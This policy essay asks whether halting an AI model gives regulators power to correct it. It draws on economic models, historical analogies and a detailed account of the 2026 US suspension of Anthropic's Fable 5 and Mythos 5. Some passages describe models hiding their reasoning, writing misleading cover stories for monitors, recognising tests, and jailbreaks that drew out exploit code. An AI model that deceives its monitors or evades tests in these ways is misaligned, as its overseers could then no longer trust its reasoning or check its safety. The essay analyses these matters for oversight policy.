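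In their model, a boss and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. The boss learns which projects are good with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. A boss who has learned this picks the project she likes best. A boss who has not learned it approves whatever the subordinate recommends, since choosing blindly could be disastrous. The subordinate's favourite project is worth a fraction α of what the boss's own favourite would be worth to her, so α measures how closely their interests agree. Leaving out the cost of investigating, the boss gets on average this share of the value of her favourite:

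E + (1 − E) × e × α

Suppose officials can work out the best fix for themselves 20 percent of the time, and the developer's engineers can do so 90 percent of the time. The engineers' choice prevails in 72 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.9). If α is 0.5, the officials get 56 percent of what their ideal fix would be worth. If α is 0.1, because the developer mainly wants the cheapest patch, they get 27 percent. They would do better if they hired more experts, which raises E, or ruled out in advance the fixes they most dislike, which raises α.

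More expertise among officials has a drawback, because engineers who think that officials will choose the fix anyway may not look very hard for a better one. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects.

A boss with too many subordinates has little time to investigate each of them, and ends up approving projects she would have rejected if she had understood them. An agency that oversees a dozen AI developers would have the same problem. Several bosses who share an aim may not do better than one, because each is tempted to leave the investigating to the others. Regulators in many countries could all wait for one of them to test a repaired model, and then rely on its result.

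Aghion and Tirole also consider a boss who lets work go ahead without her approval but can stop it later at a large loss to herself. Her position resembles that of a party that can halt an AI model. She intervenes only when she would gain more than she loses by stopping the work, so the subordinate can depart from her wishes in small ways without being stopped. She is still better placed than a halting party, because in their analysis she can choose any project once she understands it, not only stop one.

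### Checking the fix

The developer usually supplies much of the evidence that a fix works, and it may not want to supply much. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose boss can overrule him volunteers information only if he would gain more from her becoming well informed than from getting his own way while she is ignorant. If engineers can find the developer's preferred fix 90 percent of the time, the developer would share information only if the officials' favourite fix were worth, on average, more than 90 percent as much to it as its own. Few developers under threat are likely to value the officials' choice that highly. A subordinate who cannot be overruled has no such reason to stay silent, so a threat to halt may leave officials knowing less about the AI model than cooperation would.

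But a developer that hides too much may not get its model back. If officials cannot tell a version at 0.3 on the line from one at 0.8, they should expect to get 0.3. That is 0.5 from their ideal of 0.8, and they would prefer a halt to any version more than 0.4 away, so they should keep the model offline unless the developer offers more evidence. The developer will therefore allow them just enough testing to show that the version is at least 0.4.

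The officials would have got the same 0.4 if the developer had written the proposal. In this example, a halting party that relies entirely on the developer's evidence therefore gains nothing by writing the demand itself. It gets more than a veto would have won only to the extent that it can check for itself. Officials whose own tests can rule out everything below 0.5 will get 0.5.

Officials can sometimes allow for cheating by demanding more than they want, but this depends on how the test fails. If it overrates every version by up to 0.3, they can demand 1.0 and receive 0.7, which is close to their ideal and still acceptable to the developer. If every version above 0.5 passes the test equally well, a stricter demand changes nothing.

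Training can also make a test unreliable. A developer that knows which prompts officials will try can train the model to refuse those prompts but not similar ones, even if it doesn't mean to cheat. Officials can keep some prompts secret, but the model may recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes advanced internal models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If the developer's own staff cannot rely on a model's stated reasoning, officials with less access can hardly rely on it either.

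A successful test also goes out of date, because developers update their models often, and an update meant to make a model more helpful might undo part of an earlier fix. To preserve the fix, the halting party has to keep testing after the model returns, and the developer must believe that a bad result would bring another halt.

### Authority by proxy, or still a veto

One view is that a conditional halt gives the halting party correction authority by proxy. An employer who tells a carpenter to build an oak table has decided what the table will be, even if she has no carpentry experience. Similarly, a chief executive who wants a model retrained relies on engineers to choose a method, write the code and report the result. If the executive has correction authority, then relying on other people's labour and knowledge doesn't by itself rule it out.

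People who hold this view can also point out that the result depends on what the halting party wants. When that party writes the demand and can check the fix, the model ends up at 0.8 because the party wants 0.8, and would end up at 0.6 if the party wanted 0.6. Even a veto has some of this effect. Cameron argues in *The Presidential Veto* that the mere existence of the veto moderates the bills Congress writes. Similarly, a developer that expects a demand for stronger safeguards may build them before anyone threatens it, so the halting party may influence models it never halts.

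The opposing view is that a party that can halt a model still has only a veto, because the developer chooses the fix, builds it and reports on it. An employer who dislikes a carpenter's work can give new instructions halfway through or give the wood to someone else. The halting party cannot give the weights to another developer, and if it halts the model, it is left without a working one. Officials can also make demands only about the faults they have found, whereas the employer can give instructions about any part of the job.

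On this view, the comparison with a chief executive also fails. She can read internal documents, question any engineer, promote those who share her aims and ask for a second attempt. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she can raise both E and α in ways that an outsider cannot. Her authority also continues after the repair, whereas the halting party has to threaten the developer again each time it wants something else.

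The comparison with an employer is fair when officials understand a fault and can test for it. It becomes less accurate the more they rely on the developer to tell them what is wrong, what could be done about it and whether the repair has worked.

### Narrow patches

A developer can satisfy a demand exactly and leave most of the problem unsolved. For instance, Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that targeted the jailbreak officials had seen. A narrow patch can be sensible, since a broad one may block many harmless requests. But a developer under threat has an extra reason to choose a narrow patch, because it costs less and brings the model back sooner.

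The line from 0 to 1 obscures this problem because it represents strictness as one quantity. A real model has many possible faults, and a developer could move the model to 0.8 on the fault that officials named while leaving it at 0.2 on the others. If officials name a single jailbreak, their demand effectively covers only one prompt.

Defenders of authority by proxy can reply that the demand was badly written. Officials could demand that a model resist a whole class of attacks, and let independent testers devise new ones after the developer has finished, much as outsiders retested the chatbot Grok after its developer announced restrictions. This works when someone can describe the class, but if nobody outside the company knows how far the fault extends, the developer decides how broad the repair will be. The halting party can then refuse only a repair that it can show is too narrow.

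### Faults nobody can yet fix

A threat cannot make developers deliver a fix that nobody knows how to make. Mills's sources say that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have not found technical ways to control their most advanced models. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others say the companies should stop training new models altogether. The sources are anonymous and may not represent their colleagues, but a party threatening a shutdown would need to settle this disagreement before it knew what it could demand.

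If no version above 0.5 exists yet, a demand for 0.8 is effectively a permanent halt. The developer may say so openly, or it may offer the 0.5 version and call it the full repair. If the halting party cannot check this claim, the impossible demand mostly encourages a false report.

The proxy view still holds here in a limited form, because nobody else has correction authority over such a fault either. A chief executive who orders her staff to make the model safe will achieve no more than a regulator would. A halting party might still use the threat to steer research by letting a weaker model run only while the developer works on the missing method. But research progress is even harder to check than a finished repair, and a developer can easily assign many people to a problem without much hope of solving it.

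A party with a veto can still halt a model that is too dangerous to run and that nobody can repair, because halting it doesn't require specifying a fix. The case for a halt may even be stronger in this case, since negotiations wouldn't produce a better version.

### Urgent faults

Threatening to halt a model works badly when people need it to keep running. Suppose hospitals use a model to check prescriptions, and it starts to miss one dangerous combination of drugs. Switching it off would stop those errors but also remove the checks it still does well, so the hospitals need it repaired by the evening. The developer would know that a health ministry couldn't carry out a threat to halt the model without harming its own patients.

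This is the third row of the earlier table, where a halt hurts the halting party so much that the developer can offer the version it prefers. Urgency also reduces the time for checking. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who must approve a project before it becomes obsolete investigates more briefly when time is short, and sometimes not at all. They add that a subordinate with a project the boss might reject could want to submit it late so that she is less likely to find a reason to reject it, although the lateness might make her suspicious. A developer could similarly deliver an inadequate repair an hour before the ministry's deadline, so that the ministry has little time to find the problem.

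The ministry has no other developer that can repair this model. Defenders of authority by proxy can reply that an employer in an emergency also has to trust the expert, just as a patient's family has to trust a surgeon they cannot supervise. But the family can at least ask for another surgeon.

A halting party can prepare for such cases by improving its fallback. If the hospitals kept an older model ready, the ministry could switch to it while the developer repaired the new one. In the example, a halt might then be only as harmful as a version 0.3 from the ministry's ideal, instead of one 0.6 away. The developer would then have to offer at least 0.5 instead of 0.2. The ministry still wouldn't choose the repair, but it could refuse a bad one.

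### Models kept inside the company

Most organisations that can halt a public model have little power over one its developer never releases. An app store has no app to remove, a payment firm has no customers' payments to refuse and a network regulator has no public service to block. A cloud host can still switch off the model if the developer runs it on rented computers. A government can order the developer to stop using the model if the law allows this and somebody tells the government that the model exists.

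Such models may include the most capable ones. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and Pistillo, 2025) argued that the companies building the most advanced systems will be the first to use them, and found that governance of this use appeared to be absent. Governance has since become more mixed, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that regulatory frameworks vary widely in whether they cover internal use. It also warns that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them. Internal systems may also change faster than public ones because they have no customers who expect a stable product, so an assessment could soon be out of date.

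A model kept internal can still affect people outside the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concerns a security incident that occurred during internal evaluations and affected Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. Mills reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins during training.

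A threat to block only the public release of a model may even encourage this. The developer loses sales but can still use the model to do research, write code and build other products, which weakens the threat just as revenue from other markets does. Blocking the release also keeps the model from customers and independent researchers who might have found more faults.

Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told Axios in June 2026 that public release should no longer be the main safety checkpoint. Companies have strong commercial reasons to launch quickly, so there will be pressure to rush any test or approval required before release. Unreleased models can also be misused inside the company or leak to adversaries. She suggested assessing the most capable models within each company regularly, perhaps quarterly,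 and called for a government agency with enough technical skill to discuss with developers what they are building and how they test it.

Her proposal would improve officials' ability to check models more than their power to halt them. Officials would learn from quarterly assessments which models exist and what is wrong with them, and could check whether the last repair had lasted. Because the assessments would not be tied to a launch date, the developer would have less opportunity to rush them. But three months is a long time between assessments of a system that may change every week. And officials who found a serious fault could recommend a repair, but they could not threaten a halt to obtain it unless they also had the power to stop the company from using its own model.

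## How threats and recalls have worked in other fields

Governments have often been in a similar position to a party that can halt an AI model but cannot change it. A state that wants a neighbour to repeal a law can threaten to invade or stop trading, but only the neighbour's legislature can repeal it. A drug regulator can stop a clinical trial, but the company has to redesign it. Researchers have tallied the outcomes of hundreds of such disputes, which nobody can yet do for AI.

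### Military threats between states

In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, the political scientist Todd Sechser (2011) collected 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded a material change from another and threatened military force if it refused. The demands included giving up territory, admitting weapons inspectors and replacing a minister. Sechser left out threats made during a war. He also left out demands that nobody stated outright, since a target might ignore a vague demand because it had misunderstood it. He kept probable bluffs because the target could not have known at the time that they were bluffs.

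The target complied in full in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41 percent. Partial compliance counts as failure here, so the figure isn't comparable with the one for US presidents' veto threats, most of which won part of what the president wanted.

Threats succeeded half the time when the threatening state also mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres, and one time in eight when it did neither. A regulator's nearest equivalent would be a visible step towards a halt, such as opening a formal proceeding. But states probably mobilise when they care most about the outcome, so mobilisation may have been more a sign of a serious threat than the reason it worked. Sechser offers these comparisons as first checks and does not adjust for other differences between the cases.

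More surprisingly, states in his data that spent more on their armed forces than their target succeeded in 36 percent of episodes, compared with 60 percent for states that spent the same or less. Nuclear states that threatened non-nuclear ones got full compliance in only 6 of 33 episodes.

Kroenig (2013), a political scientist who studies nuclear crises, calls such results "bizarre" and argues that Sechser's coding must favour weak states. His own study, which used an older dataset, found that states with more nuclear weapons than their opponents were more likely to win crises. In the online discussion of his critique, a reader suggested that weak states make threats only when they are likely to win, because losing would hurt them too much. Kroenig replied that Sechser and his co-author had ruled this out in their appendix, but the debate's editor doubted that anyone could rule it out without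 an experiment. The dispute is unresolved, so it would be rash to conclude that weakness helps, or to assume that a government gets better fixes from AI developers simply because it can hurt them more.

### Fear of the next demand

*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) explains why a weak state might resist a strong one. A state that gives in gets a reputation for it, which may invite more demands. The threatening state could make up for this by asking for less or offering something in return. But strong states tend to underestimate how much their target cares about its reputation, so they offer too little.

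His main example is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. Stalin invaded after a campaign of threats failed. The Batten School's *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* (2022) recounts how the outgunned Finns killed thousands of Soviet soldiers and fought the invasion to a stalemate.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, give a simpler reason for resisting, which is that a target gains nothing by conceding if it expects further demands anyway. They argue that greater power makes a threat more believable but makes a promise to demand nothing more less believable. To test this, they asked a representative sample of Americans how the United States should respond to demands from China in hypothetical confrontations that varied China's power and past restraint. The results fit the argument about power. A history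 of restraint made China's promises more believable, and respondents were more willing to comply when they believed both the threats and the promises. The respondents were not leaders with a country at stake, so the experiment is better evidence for the reasoning than for what a government or a company would do.

The two explanations lead to different advice for a halting party. If a developer worries about how its concession will look to other governments, a private or more modest demand may be enough. If it expects the same government to demand more later, privacy won't help much, and the government would have to limit its future demands.

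Developers have good reason to expect more demands. Researchers keep finding new jailbreaks, and officials can hardly promise to ignore the next one, whereas a state can hand over a disputed island only once. A new government may also not keep its predecessor's promises. Cebul and colleagues point out that before dismantling Libya's nuclear programme, Muammar Gaddafi sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. The United States intervened militarily against him in 2011.

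The comparison with war is limited because a developer can sue the government that threatens it and does not expect to be conquered. Economic sanctions are more like shutdown threats, since both work by cutting off business.

### Sanctions, and the threats nobody carries out

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases in which one or more states threatened or imposed sanctions to change a target's policy. States imposed sanctions in 845 cases and only threatened them in the other 567. The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Targets gave in partly or fully in 27 percent of all cases. The figure rises to 56 percent if negotiated settlements also count as successes and the 388 cases that were unfinished or had unclear outcomes are excluded.

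Sanctions imposed by several states succeeded more often than those imposed by one, at rates of 51 and 31 percent on the strict definition. This fits the argument that a halting party may need to close a developer's other outlets, though states may find it easier to unite behind demands that were likely to succeed anyway. *Replication Data for: Success of Economic Sanctions Threats*, a dataset that draws on the same collection, reports that threats become much more effective as the economic cost to the target rises.

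Older studies had found sanctions less effective. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argued that this was partly because they looked at sanctions that were imposed and missed the threats that had succeeded without them. A target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has every reason to concede before they begin, so the sanctions that are imposed fall mostly on targets that prefer to endure them or think the threat is a bluff. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the way cases enter a sample is connected to how they turn out.

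Cases in which a government gave in to a threat of sanctions are hard to find, because that government does not want its public to know and the government that threatened it may not want to embarrass an ally. Only five of the 116 cases in the standard dataset at the time had ended at the threat stage. Drezner instead studied three areas in which US law sets out a formal procedure for threatening sanctions, so threats leave a record even when nobody carries them out.

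| What the US wanted changed | Success where it only threatened sanctions | Success where it imposed them |
|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Environmental rules | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All three | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

Counting only the 60 imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 42 percent, compared with 59 percent across all 195 cases. The gap for trade barriers is weaker evidence than the other two because it narrowly misses even a lenient test of statistical significance.

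The larger dataset shows a smaller gap. Morgan and colleagues count 262 successes, including negotiated settlements, at the threat stage and 314 after sanctions began. If every unknown outcome counts as a failure, threats succeeded in about 46 percent of the cases that ended at that stage, and sanctions succeeded in about 37 percent of the cases that went further. Carrying out a threat can therefore still work. In many of the environmental disputes, the target changed its behaviour within days of the sanctions, once it realised that the United States was not bluffing.

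Because of the selection effect, a list of blocked AI models will probably understate how often threats work. There may also be an error in the opposite direction, since Drezner notes that governments may not make threats they expect to fail. Correcting for either error requires a record of the demands themselves, and AI has no equivalent of the procedures Drezner relied on.

He also used a stricter standard than most announcements about AI safety would meet. He counted a concession as significant only if the target had put it into practice, so a trade law that was passed but not enforced did not count. Even among the trade disputes that ended with a threat, 31 of 71 did not meet this standard. A retrained model is also harder to judge than a trade concession, because an exporter can soon tell whether a customs office has really dropped a barrier.

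### Clinical holds on new drugs

Regulators that supervise a product have more expertise than a trade ministry and deal with the same companies repeatedly. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *IND Application Procedures* defines a clinical hold as an order that delays a proposed trial of an experimental drug or suspends one already under way. A company that wants to test a new drug in people applies to the FDA and may start the trial after 30 days unless the agency imposes a hold. If it does, the company must respond to the deficiencies the agency identified, and the trial stays on hold until the agency accepts the response.

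The FDA's drug centre received 1,410 initial applications in the 2013 fiscal year and put 125 of them, or 9 percent, on hold within the first 30 days. More than half of the held applications became active within a year. The most common problem was the drug's chemistry or manufacture, ahead of trial design and animal test results. Among 39 publicly disclosed holds on cancer drugs between 2016 and 2021, the median length was 74 days for holds over toxicity and 108 days for holds over manufacturing.

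Holds have since become more common. Pink Sheet, a trade publication on drug regulation, reports in *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* that the drug centre's total for the 2022 fiscal year was 380, the highest in 12 years. That total is not directly comparable with the 125, which covers only new applications. The public record of individual holds is also selective, because the information comes from the companies, as Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline While Those For Drugs Hit 12-Year High* explains. The same article lists a year-long hold on bluebird bio's gene therapy for sickle cell disease, which FDA approved in December 2023.

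In a clinical hold, the regulator identifies the fault, the company proposes a remedy, and the regulator decides whether it is good enough. This gives the regulator more influence than a veto alone, because a company that has to answer a specific objection to its dose or purity tests has little room to offer something else. The process works largely because of what both sides know beforehand. The agency publishes guidance on what it expects, and its chemists, toxicologists and doctors have read thousands of earlier applications. They can ask for the raw results of an animal study and judge them by familiar methods. No AI regulator has comparable standards for deciding whether retraining has removed a tendency to deceive.

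The timing of a hold also helps the regulator. Few patients rely on a drug that is still in early trials, so the agency loses little by stopping it, and the company should believe the threat. Holding back an AI model before release would similarly be easier than withdrawing it from millions of users. But a developer can still run an unreleased model internally, whereas a drug company can do little with an experimental drug during a hold.

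### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The most demanding fix in these records followed two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. On both flights, false readings from one sensor caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to give pilots revised instructions, and Boeing began rewriting the program while the aircraft kept flying. After the second crash, aviation authorities around the world grounded the aircraft. The FAA did so on 13 March 2019, after most other authorities, and lifted its order 20 months later, on 18 November 2020.

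Before an aircraft could carry passengers again, the FAA required several changes:

- new flight-control software, which compares two sensors, activates MCAS only once for each event and never pushes harder than the pilots can pull
- new display software, so that a warning appears when the sensors disagree
- more distance between certain wires that control the tail
- revised procedures for pilots, and training in a simulator
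- a test of the sensors and a flight without passengers for every stored aircraft

The FAA checked for itself that Boeing's changes worked. Its pilots flew the modified aircraft, and crews from several countries tried the new procedures in a simulator. The agency published the proposed changes for comment. Its inspectors also took over certifying each newly built 737 MAX, which the FAA had previously left to Boeing.

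The wiring change is better evidence of the power of a halt than the software change, which Boeing had started before the grounding. Boeing argued for leaving the wires where they were, and the FAA refused. While the fleet was grounded, the agency could insist on a design change Boeing did not want and then check that every aircraft had it, which comes close to steering.

Boeing could not avoid the halt by turning to other markets, because other countries had also grounded the 737 MAX and an airliner manufacturer needs their approval. Some kept their halts in place longer than the United States did. The European regulator waited until January 2021 to lift its halt and asked Boeing to work on a further safeguard against bad sensor readings, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023. An AI developer can more easily keep serving customers in countries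 that have not imposed a halt.

The FAA could also rely on a lot of existing engineering knowledge. Investigators could use the flight recorders to trace the failure to a sensor and then to a rule in the software, and standards for separating wires existed long before the crashes. When a language model gives a dangerous answer, its developer may be unable to find any single part that caused it. An AI regulator that copied the FAA's procedure might still not know which changes to require.

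Even trained inspectors and detailed standards had not prevented the problem. When the FAA first certified the 737 MAX, it relied partly on Boeing employees acting on its behalf and did not fully understand what MCAS could do. The long repair also left faults elsewhere in the company unfixed. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft until airlines had inspected them. This time it also stopped Boeing from increasing production until the company improved its quality control. The limit put pressure on Boeing to improve how it built all its 737s, whereas inspections could fix only the panels.

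### Driverless cars in California

Driverless cars are closer to language models, because much of their behaviour is learned from data and a company can change it by sending new software to the whole fleet. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

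California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The halt was conditional, and Cruise could apply to get the permits back after completing a list of steps. The department objected to Cruise's conduct as well as its cars, saying the company had shown officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. The department had relied on Cruise for evidence and no longer trusted the company.

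In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to fix how their software responded after a collision. It had already stopped its driverless service across the country. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. Its driverless taxis never returned to California's streets, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the business. The halt protected the public from the faulty cars but did not lead to a corrected service. General Motors could drop the business because it had other products to sell, an option that a company whose only product is an AI model does not have.

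California imposed a narrower halt on Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. On 11 November 2026 the state barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a section closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. A week later its cars were still operating on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). By the end of the month Waymo had issued two safety recalls, and one had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

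The state can easily keep a partial halt like this in place, but the company keeps most of its income and so is under less pressure. For AI, the equivalent would be blocking a model from one use, such as security research, while the rest of the service keeps running. That would be harder to enforce than a ban on freeway driving, which can be checked from a car's location, because a request for help with code may not reveal what the code is for.

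A driverless car's mistakes are also unusually visible. Police officers and passers-by see a car enter a closed road, and a regulator can count crashes per mile before and after an update. Officials can learn a good deal from this record even if they cannot inspect the software. They could track a chatbot's most common failures in a similar way, but this would not work for a rare failure that might help somebody build a weapon, because even a single case could be unacceptable.

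### Promises made under threat

Companies that repair a fault often also promise new practices, such as regular audits or prompt reports of future faults. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined what such promises achieve, using US industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They compared what happened after some of the plants committed to finding and reporting their own violations.

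Plants were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the rules. Short and Toffel argue that self-regulation depends partly on a company's own sense of obligation, which heavy-handed enforcement can weaken. It may also be that the companies that volunteered already meant to improve, and that threats drew commitments from less willing companies without making any company less likely to follow through.

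On either explanation, officials should expect less from a commitment a developer makes to get its model back online than from one it offers freely. Checking whether the developer kept its commitments would also be harder than checking a factory's emissions. An air-pollution inspector can visit a plant and measure what leaves the chimney, but an AI regulator would need access to the developer's internal tests and incident reports.

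## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's halt of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more fully documented in public than any other halt of an AI model, from the threat through the shutdown and repair to the models' return. Officials and Anthropic still disagree about what the government was asking for when the halt began.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software, and Fable 5 went to the public. The two share the same weights, so Fable 5's safety depended on the safeguards around it. At launch, Anthropic reported that its classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It had also paid outside researchers to look for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, and they had found none in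 more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic conceded that it was probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks.

According to accounts from Anthropic's side, the government knew the release was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who says that Anthropic gave notice several times and officials did not object. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person close to the company who said that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

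On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called senior officials to say its researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. It is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion.

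Officials spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1pm, according to a source at the company, the government called and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic did not comply, and at 5:21pm it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By about 10pm users had lost access to Fable 5.

News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter relied on US export law, which can treat sharing a technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. The ban therefore covered foreign customers living in the United States and some Anthropic employees. The letter did not order a general shutdown, and US citizens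 could lawfully have kept using both models.

Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Its other models kept running. A developer that already verified its users' nationality could have kept its American customers and a good part of its revenue, so the halt cost Anthropic much more than the wording of the order required.

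### Two accounts of the refusal

In the administration's account, which David Sacks gave on Saturday, Dario Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the government then acted "reluctantly". Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports that Sacks wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had patched the flaw. Other officials told Politico that the order was a last resort. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision.

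Anthropic has described the request differently. According to Nolan, Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with the company said that nobody had mentioned a national security threat before the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes, and told Axios that even then officials gave no details of it. That evening Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass and called the dispute a misunderstanding.

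These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Officials could have spent the morning discussing the bypass without calling it a threat to national security, and Amodei could have thought he was giving a technical explanation while they heard a refusal. The more important disagreement is about whether Anthropic could have avoided the halt by promising to fix the model. Sacks described a choice between fixing the model and withdrawing it, while the company's source described an order to take it down.

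Nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes. If officials would accept only a finished repair, then by Friday afternoon Anthropic could comply only by taking the AI model offline, which would also have been the result of refusing. In the model of the developer's choice set out earlier, complying would hardly have reduced the chance of a halt, so the threat of one would have given Anthropic almost no incentive to comply. Withdrawing voluntarily would still have let Anthropic's foreign staff keep working on the AI model, spared the company criminal penalties, and angered officials less.

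Officials may have been willing to accept much less. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". If a promise to start on a fix would have been enough, refusing was a serious mistake. Uren (2026) takes this view in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*. He criticises the government for having no proper process, but thinks Anthropic brushed the officials off, and that a company asked to reassess its safeguards should say yes.

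Anthropic had reasons to resist even a request that was easy to meet. It believed that every developer's safeguards had similar narrow weaknesses, and it warned in its statement that recalling models over them would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Some states resist stronger neighbours for a similar reason, because they fear further demands. Anthropic could also reasonably have thought such an order unlikely. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

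The threat therefore failed, but it was a poor test of whether threats can work. The deadline was very short, the developer says it never learned what the danger was, and the government had never carried out such a threat until it issued the order.

### Talks, and the return of Mythos 5

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend. On Monday 15 June they met officials at the Commerce Department, joined by the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Lutnick also held regular calls with the company. GMT8 Press (2026) reports that by Thursday Anthropic executives had sent him a proposal for closer cooperation and faster handling of security risks. The proposal was meant to end the government's halt.

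Both sides had reasons to settle. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public, after investors valued it at $965 billion in May. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that a government able to turn off Anthropic's models at will could hinder the listing. The suspended models were also the company's newest and most capable, and competitors could use the suspension to win over its customers.

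On 14 June, more than 80 security executives and experts published an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Four days later, Rep. Liccardo's office wrote to Lutnick in *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) that the action raised important questions for the wider AI industry. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5, and French politicians called for less dependence on technology that another country could switch off. If foreign customers move to models outside American control, a later US halt may hurt them less, but it may also remove less of the risk.

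The government's dependence on Anthropic was falling. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers after a separate dispute with the company. The defence secretary openly welcomed the shutdown. A developer in this position could not have relied on the military to press for a quick return.

Personal and political hostility made the talks harder. Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat" and that involving her had inflamed tensions. Meanwhile, another Anthropic founder, Tom Brown, took a larger part in the discussions. It is therefore hard to know how much the outcome depended on the technical repair and how much on finding someone officials were willing to deal with.

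Lutnick first eased the ban on 26 June, allowing more than 100 approved US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. He cited "significant progress" in a letter described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Fable 5 remained banned.

The version with fewer safeguards returned first. This makes sense if officials were mainly concerned about who could use the model's abilities, since they could vet a hundred organisations but not the general public. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of organisations at any time. He also recorded that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for both models, so the company was making commitments before the public version returned.

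Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, in a letter addressed to Brown instead of Amodei. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

### The new classifier

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company worked with the government to train a classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. In a very small share of cases, the model may still give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as they do with Fable 5's other classifiers.

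The repair made Fable 5 somewhat worse at ordinary work. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase. The 99 percent figure measures only how well the classifier stops one known technique. A determined attacker would try another method if the first stopped working, so the figure doesn't show how often such an attacker would fail.

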